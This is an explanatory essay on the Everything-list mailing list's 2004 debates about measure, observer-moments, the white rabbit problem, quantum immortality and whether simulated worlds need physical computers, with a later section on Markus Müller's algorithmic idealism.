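# The Everything-list in 2004: observer-moments, simulation and comp

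## What was the Everything-list, and what did its members discuss in 2004?

The Everything-list is an internet mailing list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, started it in January 1998. By 2004 its members had developed their own vocabulary, much of it acronyms, for discussing what such a collection of universes contains and what a person inside one of them should expect to see next.

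The Everything-list grew out of the Extropians list, a forum for people interested in future technology. On 15 January 1998 members of that forum were sharing a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, remarked that its ideas resembled those of the physicist Max Tegmark, although neither man cited the other. Dai wrote that the idea that all possible universes exist was probably old, but people had only recently noticed that it had non-trivial consequences. Dai doubted that the Extropians list was the right place to pursue them. Less than four hours later Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited readers to join a new list.

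In the invitation, Dai suggested five questions, one about what exists and four about what to expect. What is the set of all possible universes? What prior probability should I give to being in one universe rather than another? Why do we take the future to be more random than the past, when we take neither to be wholly random? Should we expect, before looking, that our universe has many observers, or even infinitely many? How should we predict the future and reconstruct the past? Dai also named some papers to start from. One, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was on the Doomsday Argument, which draws conclusions about how many humans will ever live from one's own place in the order of births. The others, by Schmidhuber and Tegmark, gave members their two working models of "everything".

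### Two models

In Tegmark's model, every mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract objects with relations between them, exists physically. The whole numbers with addition are a very simple structure. Our universe is another, complex enough to have parts that are aware of themselves. *The mathematical universe*, a later essay, summarizes the idea's appeal: our universe is mathematically possible, so it exists, along with every other possible structure.

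Schmidhuber's model uses programs instead of Tegmark's mathematical structures. A universe is whatever a program computes, and every program runs. One short master program can run them all. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so a program that never finishes does not hold up the others.

Tegmark's collection is larger than Schmidhuber's because it includes structures that no computer could generate, such as a universe containing a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Schmidhuber's model excludes such universes, which some members came to see as a defect. Hal Finney, a software developer and one of the list's most regular writers, credited Dai with the thought experiment that exposed it. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) argued that a weighting based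 on programs gives halting oracles a probability of zero, and that nobody should build a theory of everything on that weighting without being certain that oracles are impossible. The advantage of Schmidhuber's model is that probabilities can be based on the lengths of programs, whereas Tegmark's structures come with no obvious rule for counting one more than another.

### Measure and the universal distribution

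Such a rule is necessary if everything exists. The sun rises tomorrow in some universes and not in others, so you can't predict what you will see just from knowing that both happen. List members used the term *measure* for a number assigned to universes, or to experiences, that serves as a probability when all of them are real. If two kinds of universe fit everything you have seen so far, and the first has three times the measure of the second, the probability of finding yourself in the first is 75 per cent.

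The weighting that members discussed most was the universal distribution, which gives an object more weight the shorter the programs that produce it. A program of *n* bits has weight 2^-*n*, so a 10-bit program has about a billion (2^30) times the weight of a 40-bit program.

In January 2004, Jesse Mazer asked why short programs should weigh more than long ones. Mazer argued that if every distinct program is equally likely, simple laws are a miracle, because only finitely many programs lie below any given level of complexity and infinitely many lie above it. For example, there are 2,046 strings of at most 10 bits and infinitely many longer ones. Mazer (2004), in *Re: Why no white talking rabbits?*, quoted Finney's answer, which imagines a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, being fed an endless tape of random bits. If the machine reads only the first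 *L* bits, the rest make no difference, so all the tapes that begin with those *L* bits are the same program. They make up a fraction 1/2^*L* of all tapes. Finney treated every endless tape as equally likely, and it follows that shorter programs weigh more.

Mazer was not satisfied, because a machine that never halts might go on to read every bit. The usual fix is to allow only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The machine can then run forever on a finite program, and the weights of all the programs add up to no more than 1, as probabilities must.

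In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) later gave the full definition, in which the measure of any pattern of information is the fraction of all possible input strings that make the machine print it. A pattern with many short programs therefore gets weight from each. Finney valued this distribution because it is "dominant", meaning that changing the universal machine changes the weights by no more than a constant factor. But that constant can be very large. It depends on how many bits one machine needs to imitate the other, and if the translation takes 50 bits, the factor can reach 2^50, about a million billion. A 30-bit advantage on one machine can therefore disappear on another. Mazer found a 1999 message in the archive that illustrates the same problem: for any given string, one can construct a universal machine that makes the string's complexity as large or as small as one likes.

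### Observer-moments and two rules for sampling them

Measure is assigned to universes, but people want to know about their own experience. Many members therefore used the *observer-moment*, one brief conscious experience of one observer, as their unit. Your present observer-moment includes the sight of this sentence and whatever you now remember of the previous one. Those memories are part of the moment itself, as Saibal Mitra stressed in an exchange that Hawthorne (2004) quoted at length in *Re: measure and observer moments*. The idea of observer-moments was nearly as old as the list. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, had already considered a set of "observer-instants", each coded as a finite string of bits and weighted by the universal distribution.

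Members never quite settled what counts as a single observer-moment. A later message, *What is an observer moment?*, distinguished physical observer-moments from psychological ones. A psychological observer-moment includes all the states that the observer could not tell apart by any subjective test. It may therefore cover a great many physical ones, so the number of moments depends on which kind one counts.

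There were two competing rules for turning these weights into expectations. Under the *absolute self-sampling assumption*, or ASSA, you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, each with a chance proportional to its measure. If only a hundred existed, with equal weights, and ninety of them included the sight of a blue sky, you should give a 90 per cent probability to yours being one of the ninety. Finney, who called it the "absolute self selection assumption", summarised it as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", and admitted that this seemed to allow you to be a table or the number 3.

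Under the narrower *relative self-sampling assumption*, or RSSA, you reason as if your next observer-moment were drawn only from the possible successors of your present one. Bruno Marchal, a Brussels researcher who was trying to derive physics from the hypothesis that minds are computable, repeated his standard example in *Re: Is the universe computable* (Marchal, 2004). A machine copies you and reconstitutes one copy in Sydney and another in Beijing. Before the copying, you should give each city a probability of one half, even if one reconstitution happens later than the other. Other people's experiences are irrelevant to this bet because none of them continues yours. The odds can also be uneven. *RE: Copies Count* (Finney, 2005) quotes Stathis Papaioannou's description of a teleporter that gives you a 90 per cent chance of waking in Moscow because that is the relative measure of your successor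 there.

### White rabbits

An ensemble of everything includes universes where the laws of physics hold until this evening, and then a white rabbit appears and talks. The *white rabbit problem* is to explain why we never see such things. If a hundred bits were enough to describe tomorrow, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, possible tomorrows. If only one of them obeyed the laws we know, someone who gave them all equal weight should be almost certain that tomorrow will break those laws.

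Finney's solution was the universal distribution. In *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience*, Finney (2001) had explained to the Extropians that the programs that generate lawful experiences like ours are much shorter than those that generate chaotic ones, and hence more probable. A program that follows the laws but makes one exception for a rabbit must also specify the rabbit and when and where it appears. If that takes 30 extra bits, the rabbit's world has about a billionth of the lawful world's weight. This makes any particular rabbit very improbable, but there are very many possible rabbits. Their combined weight stays small only if the code that allows exceptions at all also takes a good number of bits, and how many it takes depends on the choice of universal machine.

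Eric Hawthorne wanted to explain order without using program lengths. In *Re: Why no white talking rabbits?*, Hawthorne (2004) argued that most arrangements of information could never give rise to an observer, so their number doesn't matter, and that only observable patterns, which must be orderly enough for an observer to emerge, need to be compared with one another. This accounts for order in the past, but it does much less to explain why order should continue and leaves Mazer's question about weights unanswered, because observers could already have evolved in a universe that is orderly for billions of years and then produces one white rabbit.

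### The threads of 2004

January was by far the busiest month. The surviving mirror of the archive numbers its messages in order, from 5007 on 6 January to 6021 on 26 December. That is roughly a thousand messages for the year, about 300 of them sent before February.

The thread "Is the universe computable" ran through most of January and covered both whether a computer could in principle generate our universe and whether any computer has to. On 6 January a member named Frank wondered what would happen if a simulated universe departed from its regularities. He suggested that it might end, that pink elephants might appear everywhere, or that this was already happening, which was the option he liked. Hawthorne (2004), in *Re: Is the universe computable?*, replied by describing the multiverse as one very long string of quantum bits that holds all its possible states at once. A universe is then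 an ordered path through some of those states, and nothing needs to compute it. Later in the month Eugen Leitl and Marchal disagreed about whether mathematics is a product of brains. Under comp, Marchal's name for the computability hypothesis, physics instead comes from mathematics, a conclusion that Marchal (2004), in *Re: Is the universe computable*, called "more a theorem than an opinion". Stephen Paul King, in *Re: Is the universe computable*, objected that no classical system can fully describe a quantum one, except in the simplest cases.

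On 9 January, Finney (2004) opened *Peculiarities of our universe* with two facts that a theory of all universes ought to explain. We see no sign of other intelligent life, although we might expect to find ourselves in a universe crowded with observers. And small changes to the constants of physics would apparently make life like ours impossible. Finney suspected that these were a single puzzle, and restated the second fact as a question that does not depend on what counts as a small change: what fraction of computer programs produce universes with observers in them? The fraction appeared to be tiny, and Finney saw nothing in such a theory that would have predicted this. John Mikes, in *Re: Peculiarities of our universe*, thought the puzzle relied too much on human-style minds, since quite different physical systems might support something that serves the same function. Another thread, *Why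 no white talking rabbits?*, with Mazer, Finney and Hawthorne, had started by the next day.

The thread "Request for a glossary of acronyms", which ran in January and February, soon turned into an argument about whether ASSA and RSSA can both be right. George Levy held that the two rules were incompatible, and compared an absolute probability distribution over observer-moments to an absolute frame of reference in space, which physicists no longer use. Mazer (2004), in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, asked for a case in which the two rules would predict different experiences. Levy (2004), in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, replied that the observer is the only assumption anyone needs. Mitra and Mazer continued the discussion in the thread "measure and observer moments", where they debated whether absolute measure determines relative measure. Hawthorne tentatively suggested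 there that time is the dimension along which states of one universe can come to differ.

Three threads stand out in April. In "Computational irreducibility and the simulability of worlds", King objected to Marchal that a computation needs at least one step, and that a timeless realm of mathematics has no time in which to take it. Hal Ruhl (2004), in *Re: Computational irreducibility and the simulability of worlds*, proposed a scheme in which a "Nothing" with no information and an "Everything" with all information define each other, and the boundary between them can never stay still. In "conversation with a Bayesian", Dai and Finney discussed whether someone who becomes certain that everything exists has any reason to act differently. A post by Dai led Ruhl to ask, in "Definitation of Observers", what members meant by "observer". Hawthorne (2004), in *Re: Definitation of Observers*, defined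 an observer as a physical process that stores information about its surroundings and builds symbolic models of them and of itself.

Few threads from May to December are easy to identify, and the ones described below don't account for all the traffic in those months. In July, Marchal was explaining modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, to Mazer because Marchal's derivation of physics rests on it. He also wrote up the argument for a conference in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004) and thanked his correspondents on the list.

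The main thread in October was "Observation selection effects", which dealt with puzzles about chance. Finney (2004), in *RE: Observation selection effects*, discussed one that Papaioannou had supplied. Behind one door are 1,000 people and behind another 10; you toss a coin to choose a door and step into a dark room. Someone who reasons as a random member of the whole crowd will be about 99 per cent sure of being in the fuller room, yet the coin gives each room a probability of one half. The thread also covered the two-envelope paradox, in which a plausible calculation seems to show that you should always swap your envelope for the other. Norman Samish, in *Re: Observation selection effects*, saw that the same reasoning would apply whichever envelope you had picked, so it had to be wrong, but cheerfully admitted being unable to say why. Brent Meeker proposed a solution, and Mazer (2004),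 in *RE: Observation selection effects*, replied to it on 5 October.

In November, Ruhl returned to the Everything and the Nothing in "An All/Nothing multiverse model". Ruhl had likened the instability of the Nothing to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Eric Cavalcanti objected that the theorem has a precise meaning within the axioms of mathematics and no meaning outside them. Ruhl (2004), in *Re: An All/Nothing multiverse model*, was still revising the model on 26 December, trying to rid the theory of all information and find an origin for change.

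### The archives

Two archives preserve the messages of 2004. One is a mirror on GitHub, which covers 1998 to 2009 and whose pages date from February 2018. The other is the Mail Archive, a public archive of mailing lists. Google Groups also holds old messages, including Finney's of July 2005. Links in the posts often lead to an earlier archive at a site called eScribe. Mazer (2004), in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, sent such links to Marchal, who had been unable to find one of Mazer's posts there and had recovered it from his own computer. Not every contribution reached the list. Ruhl (2004), in *Re: An All/Nothing multiverse model*, reproduced Cavalcanti's objections because they had arrived by e-mail and Ruhl had not seen them on the list.

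## How likely is it to be one observer-moment rather than another?

In January 2004, Finney answered the white rabbit problem by giving more weight to universes with simple laws and initial conditions. Mazer objected that complex laws would be the norm if every program counted equally.

Weighting programs by length removes the objection, and equal weights are impossible anyway because there are infinitely many programs. If each had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if each had zero weight, the total would be zero. Any weights that add up to 1 must put nearly all of the total on programs below some finite length. That length could still be a billion bits, though, so this argument alone does not make our laws likely to be simple. To reach that conclusion, Finney also needs the bits fed to the machine to behave like tosses of a fair coin, and the machine must not be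 one on which short programs produce rabbits.

In May 2005 Paddy Leahy, whom Finney quoted in the thread "White Rabbit vs. Tegmark", was suspicious of such choices because you can get whatever answer you like by picking the right measure. He suspected that people in an obviously complex universe would be writing papers in support of "natural" measures that favour complexity. No measure can favour complexity without limit, for the reason just given, but one could easily favour million-bit programs over hundred-bit ones, and the idea that everything exists doesn't rule that out.

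Even with an agreed measure on universes, you still need to know which of them contain observers. In "Peculiarities of our universe", Finney asked what fraction of programs produce observers. A 20-bit program may have an enormous weight, but it probably produces none. Finney preferred to ask about programs because the usual evidence for fine-tuning depends on the scale at which it is drawn. Tegmark had published a chart of two physical constants on which life was possible only in a tiny region, but he could have zoomed in until the region looked huge. A fraction of programs doesn't have this problem, although it does depend on how you weight the programs. Finney allowed that the answer might simply be a mathematical fact, like the distribution of the primes.

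The number of observers in each universe matters too. If one universe has half the weight of another but a thousand times as many observers, you are 500 times as likely to be in it, assuming you reason as if you were a random observer. This makes our apparently empty universe puzzling. Finney expected our descendants to take control of wasteful natural processes throughout space, and thought self-reproducing probes were almost within reach, yet we see no sign that anyone has taken such control or launched such probes.

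Mazer disliked the two-step procedure of weighing universes first and counting observers afterwards, which Mazer thought depended on a dualistic view of mind and body. Mazer preferred to put the measure directly on experiences, and hoped to avoid choosing it by hand. On 11 January Mazer admitted to being attracted to circular definitions, in which the true measure is the only one that satisfies a set of constraints, as with simultaneous equations.

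### Mazer's two measures

On 1 February Mazer described how such a circle might work. Every observer-moment has an absolute measure, or "probability-of-being", and every pair of observer-moments has a relative measure, or "probability-of-becoming". Each kind of measure helps determine the other.

The relative measure depends on how similar the candidate moment is to your current one and on the candidate's absolute measure. You should not expect to find yourself in the White House as George W. Bush a moment from now, because his memories and personality are so different from yours. A conversation with an intelligent white rabbit might fit your memories quite well, but you should not expect one either, because moments like that have a low absolute measure.

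In turn, a moment has a high absolute measure if many other moments of high absolute measure lead to it. Mazer compared this to Google's ranking of web pages, in which a page ranks highly if many highly ranked pages link to it. If there were only one solution, you would know to regard yourself as randomly selected from all observer-moments, weighted by absolute measure.

Three days later Mazer added a consistency condition. Pick an observer-moment at random by absolute measure, then pick its successor by relative measure. The chance of ending up at any particular moment should be the same as if you had picked it directly. After all, your present moment is also the next moment of the one before. In symbols, for every moment B:

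P(B) = the sum, over all moments X, of P(B|X) × P(X)

Here P(X) is the absolute measure of X and P(B|X) is the relative measure of B after X. Mazer compared this to a physical system at equilibrium, whose parts keep moving while the probability of each overall state stays the same.

An example with three moments, A, B and C, shows how the equations work. Its numbers do not come from the list. A leads to B or C with probability 1/2 each. B always leads to A. C leads to A or back to C with probability 1/2 each. B receives half of A's weight and nothing else, so P(B) is half of P(A). C receives half of A's weight and keeps half of its own, so P(C) equals P(A). Since the weights add up to 1, A has 0.4, B has 0.2 and C has 0.4. These weights also satisfy the equation for A, which receives all of B's 0.2 and half of C's 0.4, for a total of 0.4.

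Mitra recognised this as a standard problem in algebra. If you write the relative measures as a matrix, the absolute measure is its eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, a list of weights that the matrix leaves unchanged.

There may be more than one such list. If each moment leads only to itself, the equations reduce to P(A) = P(A) and so on, and any absolute measure will fit. The same problem arises, less severely, whenever the moments fall into separate groups with no path between them, because nothing determines how much weight each group should have. Google's formula avoids this by including a small chance of jumping to any page at random. Mazer could have done something similar, having allowed a small probability that your next experience will be very different from your present one. If every moment has some chance of leading to every other and there are finitely many of them, the solution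 is unique.

Memory causes a more serious problem. Suppose you never forget anything. Each of your moments then contains more than the last, so you never return to an earlier one. Your first moment has no predecessor, so the equation gives it a weight of zero. Your second moment gets all its weight from the first, so its weight is also zero, and so is the weight of every later moment. Mazer's equations can give someone a positive weight only if some weight flows back to the beginnings of lives, which means that some experiences must lead to others in which nearly everything is forgotten.

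### Similarity

The example above started from known relative measures, but Mazer knew neither the relative nor the absolute measures. Even knowing the absolute measures would not determine the relative ones. Mazer pointed out to Mitra that three moments give six unknown relative measures but only three equations. In fact, only two of these equations are independent, because any two imply the third. The remaining information has to come from the similarity between moments.

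Levy objected that an absolute measure presupposes an objective reality. Mazer answered that believing in objective relative measures does too, and that a truly subjective approach would be like Dai's, in which observers can make any assumptions they like about probabilities. Mazer himself thought a theory of consciousness would one day specify exactly how relative measure depends on similarity and absolute measure.

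Finney later asked how anyone could calculate these transitions in advance, given that copies of a person might exist in the past, in the future or in distant universes. In June 2005, in the thread "Many Pasts? Not according to QM", Mazer suggested a formula. The relative measure of *x* after *y* is S(y→x) × P(x), where S is a number for how similar *x* is to *y*. Mazer derived one equation for each of three moments, and thought that the three might have a single solution. The equation for A is:

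The sum, over all moments X, of S(A→X) × P(X) = 1

The arrows in this equation run the wrong way for Mazer's purpose. As it stands, it only makes the chances of all the moments that could follow A add up to 1. To keep A's weight constant, you need the arrows that lead into A:

The sum, over all moments X, of S(X→A) × P(X) = 1

Both kinds of equation have to hold. They are the same if similarity is symmetrical, but then people would pass from B to A as often as from A to B, so experience would run backwards as often as forwards. Similarity presumably isn't symmetrical, because later moments include memories of earlier ones but not the reverse. That leaves six equations for three unknowns, which usually have no solution, so the theory of consciousness would need a very special similarity function.

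### Does a copy count for more if someone will copy it again?

Mazer had taken part of the idea from a thought experiment in which a machine makes two copies of you and later makes many more copies of one of them. Mazer thought the one that would be copied again should have a higher absolute measure, because more future observer-moments reinforce it.

The equations do not give this result. Suppose you have an even chance of becoming either copy, L or R, so that each receives half of your weight. If a machine later makes ten copies of R, they split R's half and get a twentieth each, while L's single successor gets all of L's half. R's own weight does not change, just as a web page doesn't rise in Google's ranking by linking to more pages. Mazer's other rule, that you are more likely to become a moment of high absolute measure, could make R more likely than L, but only if R already had more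 weight.

The claim makes more sense with Mazer's original wording, in which a moment gains weight by being a likely "next experience" *or* a likely "past experience" of other moments. The later equations include only the first kind of link. Suppose instead that all eleven final moments have equal weight and pass it back to the copy they remember being. R then has ten elevenths of the weight and L has one eleventh. This is the result Mazer wanted, but it strangely implies that someone could change your chance of having become R in the morning by deciding that evening to make ten more copies of R.

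### Mitra's single measure

Mitra (2004), in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, saw no need for two measures or for a theory of consciousness. Only the absolute measure is basic. If you are in state S now, the probability that you will be in state S' in an hour is

P(S'|S) = P(S') / P(S)

The formula works because S', your state an hour from now, includes the memory of having been in S, so nobody can be in S' without having been in S. The ratio is then a conditional probability by the ordinary definition.

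Mazer asked what would stop your experience from jumping between radically different observer-moments. Mitra answered that you couldn't tell if it did, because all you know about your previous experiences is what you remember now. In Mitra's view, it is enough to show that moments with inconsistent memories have a low absolute measure.

Mazer then found a problem with the formula. If you put it into the consistency condition for three moments, each of the three terms equals P(A), so they add up to 3P(A) instead of P(A). Mitra agreed that the formula does not hold in general and added the restriction that S' must be consistent with only one earlier state. The sum then has only one term and equals P(A), as required.

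This restriction excludes amnesia. Suppose that two different states, each with weight 0.05, both lead to the same S', in which you have forgotten which of them you were in. S' then has weight 0.10, and by Mitra's formula the probability of reaching it from each state is 0.10/0.05, or 200 per cent. The exception matters because people forget things all the time. Mitra (2004), in *Re: measure and observer moments*, later made the problem harder to avoid by proposing that an observer-moment is a probability distribution over exact brain states, since nobody is aware of everything their brain stores. A moment that leaves out some of this information is more likely to fit several different pasts.

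Mazer's equations therefore give everyone zero weight unless people forget, whereas Mitra's formula works only if they don't.

### Quantum immortality

The two also disagreed about death. *Quantum immortality* is the idea that your experience never ends. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. If a quantum event decides whether a gun aimed at you fires, you survive in at least one branch. The argument is that you can't experience the branches in which you die, so you should expect to find yourself alive however many times you repeat this.

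Mazer built this idea into the equations by assuming that the relative measures of all your possible next moments add up to 1. Mitra rejected it, and thought it arises only if you treat relative measure as fundamental. If you derive everything from absolute measure, the measures of your possible next moments may add up to less than the measure of your current one.

For example, suppose your present moment has weight 0.10 and its only successors have weights 0.06 and 0.02. On Mitra's formula, you have a 60 per cent chance of the first and a 20 per cent chance of the second, and the remaining 20 per cent is the chance of death. (Mitra was more cautious, saying that the conditional probability is no longer well defined in such cases.) Mazer's rule makes the two chances add up to 100 per cent. If both successors are equally similar to your present moment, you have a 75 per cent chance of the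 first and a 25 per cent chance of the second.

But Mazer cannot accept these absolute weights. A 75 per cent chance of passing from a moment of weight 0.10 to the first successor would give that successor a weight of at least 0.075, but it has only 0.06. Either the absolute weights are wrong or some of your weight goes to moments quite unlike your present one. On Mazer's view, dying might therefore mean becoming someone with almost none of your memories, which many people would find hard to tell apart from death.

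Another argument supports Mitra's side, though neither of them made it in this exchange. Suppose that your present moment has weight 0.10 and that your successors' weights also total 0.10 in every later hour. If you never forget anything, all these moments are different, so after ten hours their combined weight is 1.1. But the weights of all observer-moments can total only 1. The absolute measure of someone with a perfect memory must therefore shrink in the long run. Extremely old observer-moments may exist, but you should not expect yours to be one of them.

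### Müller's theory

Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, has since developed a mathematical theory of what an observer should expect to see next. *Law without law* (Müller 2017) starts from the single postulate that the chances of what any observer sees next are those given by universal induction, a general method of extrapolating from past data.

The usual method in physics is to predict what will happen in the world, find your own place in it and work out from that what you will see. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) argues that this method fails when there may be several copies of you. One example is the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from random matter, with false memories. A cosmological theory may predict how many of these there are, but you can't work out from physics alone how strongly to suspect that you are one. Giving every copy an equal chance doesn't help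 if there are infinitely many, each slightly less like you than the one before.

Müller's solution is to leave the external world out of the postulates. The basic unit is a *self state*, a pattern that completely describes an observer at one moment. It is close to the list's observer-moment but need not be conscious. *Realism about the external world* (2026) makes this explicit and specifies that self states are discrete and form a countably infinite set. Müller is willing to treat the whole Earth as a self state.

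In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each change adds one bit to the end. Let M(*x*) be the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits, prints something that begins with *x*. If your state is 1001, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(10011) / M(1001). This is Mitra's formula, and it works for the reason Mitra gave, which is that nobody forgets anything, since 10011 can only have come from 1001. The model doesn't need Mazer's similarity function, because a continuation is likely if a short program can produce it along with what came before.

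However, Müller's view of death is closer to Mazer's. A program can print 1001 and then run forever without printing another bit, so the weights of 10010 and 10011 add up to less than the weight of 1001. In Mitra's arithmetic, this gap would be the chance of death. Under Müller's second postulate there is no such chance, because you always move from your current self state to another one. Müller also argues that switching off a computer simulation that runs without outside interference would leave the future experiences of its inhabitants essentially unchanged.

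In *Algorithmic idealism*, a talk with the same main title as the 2024 paper, Müller (2026) presented two theorems that connect the bit model with ordinary physics. According to the first, if your self state holds enough data about a world with computable laws, the probabilities of universal induction come ever closer to those of physics. Laws that have held so far will therefore probably continue to hold, and white rabbits are unlikely. Müller also counts a result as a prediction only if it does not depend on the choice of universal machine, which removes the choice that troubled Mazer and Finney. On this view, you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, because what you should expect next depends only on your self state. Induction from a state full of orderly memories predicts that life on your planet will go on as usual.

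The second theorem concerns why you should seem to live in such a world. Starting from an empty string, the probability that your experience will come to match a given computable world is at least 2^-*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. If one world's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, its minimum probability is about a thousand times lower. Finney's argument also favored simple laws, but he started with universes and looked for observers in them, whereas Müller starts with an observer's states and derives the appearance of a universe. The theorem gives only a minimum for each world, so it does not by itself show that simple worlds receive most of the total probability.

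Müller regards the perfect memory of the bit model as unrealistic and is working on a version that allows forgetting. In one possible version, you wander among the self states forever and visit each infinitely many times. You seem to live in one world until some event erases most of your memory, and you eventually find yourself in another. Mazer's equations required something very similar in 2004, with weight flowing from the ends of lives back to their beginnings.

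None of the 63 references in Müller's 2024 paper is to the Everything-list, but one is to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) by Schmidhuber, whose earlier work had prompted the list.

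## Does a simulated world need a physical computer to run it?

In a 2001 draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, published in 2003, Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulations of its ancestors, since a planet-sized computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in under a ten-millionth of a second. So either almost every civilisation like ours dies out before reaching that stage, or almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. If almost everyone does, you almost certainly do too, because your experiences would be the same either way.

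Bostrom assumed that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Members of the Everything-list asked what counts as running a program. The number of simulated people depends on the answer. If storing a record of a simulation counts as running it, every backup copy increases that number.

### Carlton's coins

In January 2004 Pete Carlton posed this question with a thought experiment based on the Game of Life, a simple world devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of a grid is either live or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Carlton imagined a Life world containing two conscious beings who are talking and showing each other pictures. He then imagined running that world on a huge array of coins, with heads for live and tails for dead, by turning coins over at each step as the rules require, and asked whether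 the coins implement a world.

If they do, Carlton went on, you could leave the coins where they are and lay out each new generation in fresh coins on top of the last. Nobody touches the finished stack, but you could still point to one layer after another and call each the current step. If the idle stack also implements a world, Carlton thought you could go all the way to Platonism, the view that abstract objects exist whether or not anything physical corresponds to them. Knocking the stack over, melting it or throwing it into a black hole would then presumably make no difference to the two beings.

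Finney, replying on 20 January, accepted both the flipped coins and the layered ones. The idle stack was harder. Someone must have laid it down, so an implementation had certainly taken place, and the question was whether it was still going on. Finney doubted that this had a yes-or-no answer, because you can't say exactly where the implementation is in space either. It might include the gaps between the coins, or the small calculator that looks up what each coin should do next. (A square of nine coins has only 512 arrangements, so a short table is enough.)

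Finney then gave two answers and admitted that they contradict each other. One answer, from the philosophical literature, is that a trace of a program does not implement it. Finney recommended a paper by David Chalmers as a starting point for reading that literature. The layers of an idle stack do not act on one another, and the stack doesn't show what would have happened if a coin had been different. Turning over one coin by hand while someone is flipping coins by the rules can change up to nine coins at the next step, but turning one over in the finished stack leaves the layer above unchanged.

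This requirement addresses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, with a suitable dictionary, you can match the successive states of a rock to those of any program. Such a dictionary covers only the states the rock actually goes through. Chalmers wanted an implementation to also match the program in cases that don't actually occur.

### The Wei Dai heuristic

Finney's other answer was that the idle stack does count, because it adds to the measure of the simulated world. This followed from what Finney called the "Wei Dai heuristic", which Finney had discussed in several messages over the preceding days. Under this rule, a simulation has more weight the easier it is to find in the universe that hosts it. Finney cautioned that Dai had suggested the idea but did not necessarily advocate it.

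The rule is an application of the universal distribution. A program can produce the two beings' world in two stages, first generating our universe and then picking out the coins. Every extra bit it needs to find the coins halves its weight. Suppose that a simulation fills a fraction *f* of its host. If you divide the host into 1/*f* equal parts, it takes about log2(1/*f*) bits to say which part to look in, and that many extra bits multiply the weight by *f*. A simulation that fills 1/1,024 of its host therefore takes 10 bits to find and receives 1/1,024 of the host's weight. (This calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Finney's message.)

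Doubling the size of the simulation saves one bit and so doubles its weight, just as running it twice would. Finney recalled in 2002 that Dai's original proposal also treated running on a computer twice as big as equivalent to running twice as often. The stack matters for the same reason. If the coins lie undisturbed for a thousand times as long as it took to lay them down, they occupy far more of our universe's history, and a program can find them with about ten fewer bits. Once they have melted, no short program can read the simulated world out of them, so Carlton's black hole would make a difference after all.

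The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* traces the idea to a message of 21 January 1999. A week earlier, Finney still hoped to define objectively whether a program has run, and he thought it didn't matter how fast or how many times it ran. Dai objected that if everything exists, this would give every conscious experience the same measure, so there could be only finitely many of them.

The heuristic replaces the yes-or-no question with a question of degree, which helps with Putnam's rock. Finney considered the billions of collisions between water molecules, some of which form the same pattern as the firing of your neurons while you think. But to pick out those collisions, a program would apparently need to contain a full simulation of your neurons, so the water adds almost nothing to your measure. *Information content of the brain*, another message from 1999, considers a program that only counts.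 It is about 100 bits long and eventually prints a number that encodes all 10^39 bits of a brain's lifetime history. But specifying where that number is takes another 10^39 bits, which is more than it takes to simulate the brain.

A small computer next to an obvious landmark is easy to find, even though it fills almost none of its universe. In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007), members discussed whether you should therefore want a conspicuous arrow pointing at yourself. Dai, who by then had given up the theory behind the heuristic, thought it might imply that you should prefer to have such an arrow, other things being equal. But it wouldn't follow that you should build one, since the resources might do more good elsewhere and the gain in measure was unclear.

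The heuristic also makes the weight of a life depend on facts that nobody living it could detect. Kory Heath (2004) pointed out that the inhabitants of a simulated world can see little of what runs it. For example, a single row of cells following a simple rule can run a three-dimensional world, and its inhabitants will still see three dimensions.

The host computer would matter more practically to anyone who wanted to leave the simulation. On 27 March 2004 Dai posted "escape from simulation" to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. Dai later argued in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that if Tegmark is right, universes with far more computing power than ours probably run many simulations of our universe, and that we could probably leave some of these simulations, for example by exploiting a flaw in the host's software or hardware.

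### Worlds that nobody runs

Hawthorne (2004), in *Computational complexity of "running" the multiverse*, assumed that a single moment of our universe contains 10^88 bits and that its history so far contains 3 × 10^60 distinguishable moments. A computer would need about 2^(10^148) steps to try out every possible history of that size. Hawthorne preferred to think of the multiverse as a vast passive memory, but was uneasy about this too, because nothing happens in a memory.

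Heath's version of the puzzle, which King quoted on 27 January, leaves out even the original run. In his imagined world, the state of each cell depends on its neighbours one tick later as well as one tick earlier, so you can't simply compute it forwards. You could, however, go through all possible four-dimensional blocks of bits, each containing a whole history, and throw away those that break the rule. Some of the remaining blocks may contain patterns that look just like conscious beings with a sense of passing time. Heath asked whether they became conscious when their block was checked against the rule or later, when someone played it back.

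Leitl similarly asked Marchal whether, if a machine computes a history and keeps a complete record, the first run is "magical" and the record "dead meat". Marchal answered on 19 January that computations are never run. In his view, they exist once and for all, like the decimals of pi, and time passes only for the observers inside them, who each take their own instant to be now. Even a list of all the possible states is unnecessary, because the states need only exist in a logical sense.

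### Marchal's argument

This answer depends on comp, which Marchal restated on 28 January as three assumptions:

1. There is some level of description at which a working digital replacement of you would make no difference that you could notice.
2. The Church thesis is true: anything that any method can compute, every universal computer can compute.
3. Arithmetical realism is true: statements about whole numbers, such as "1 + 1 = 2" or "this program will stop", are true or false independently of us and of any physical universe.

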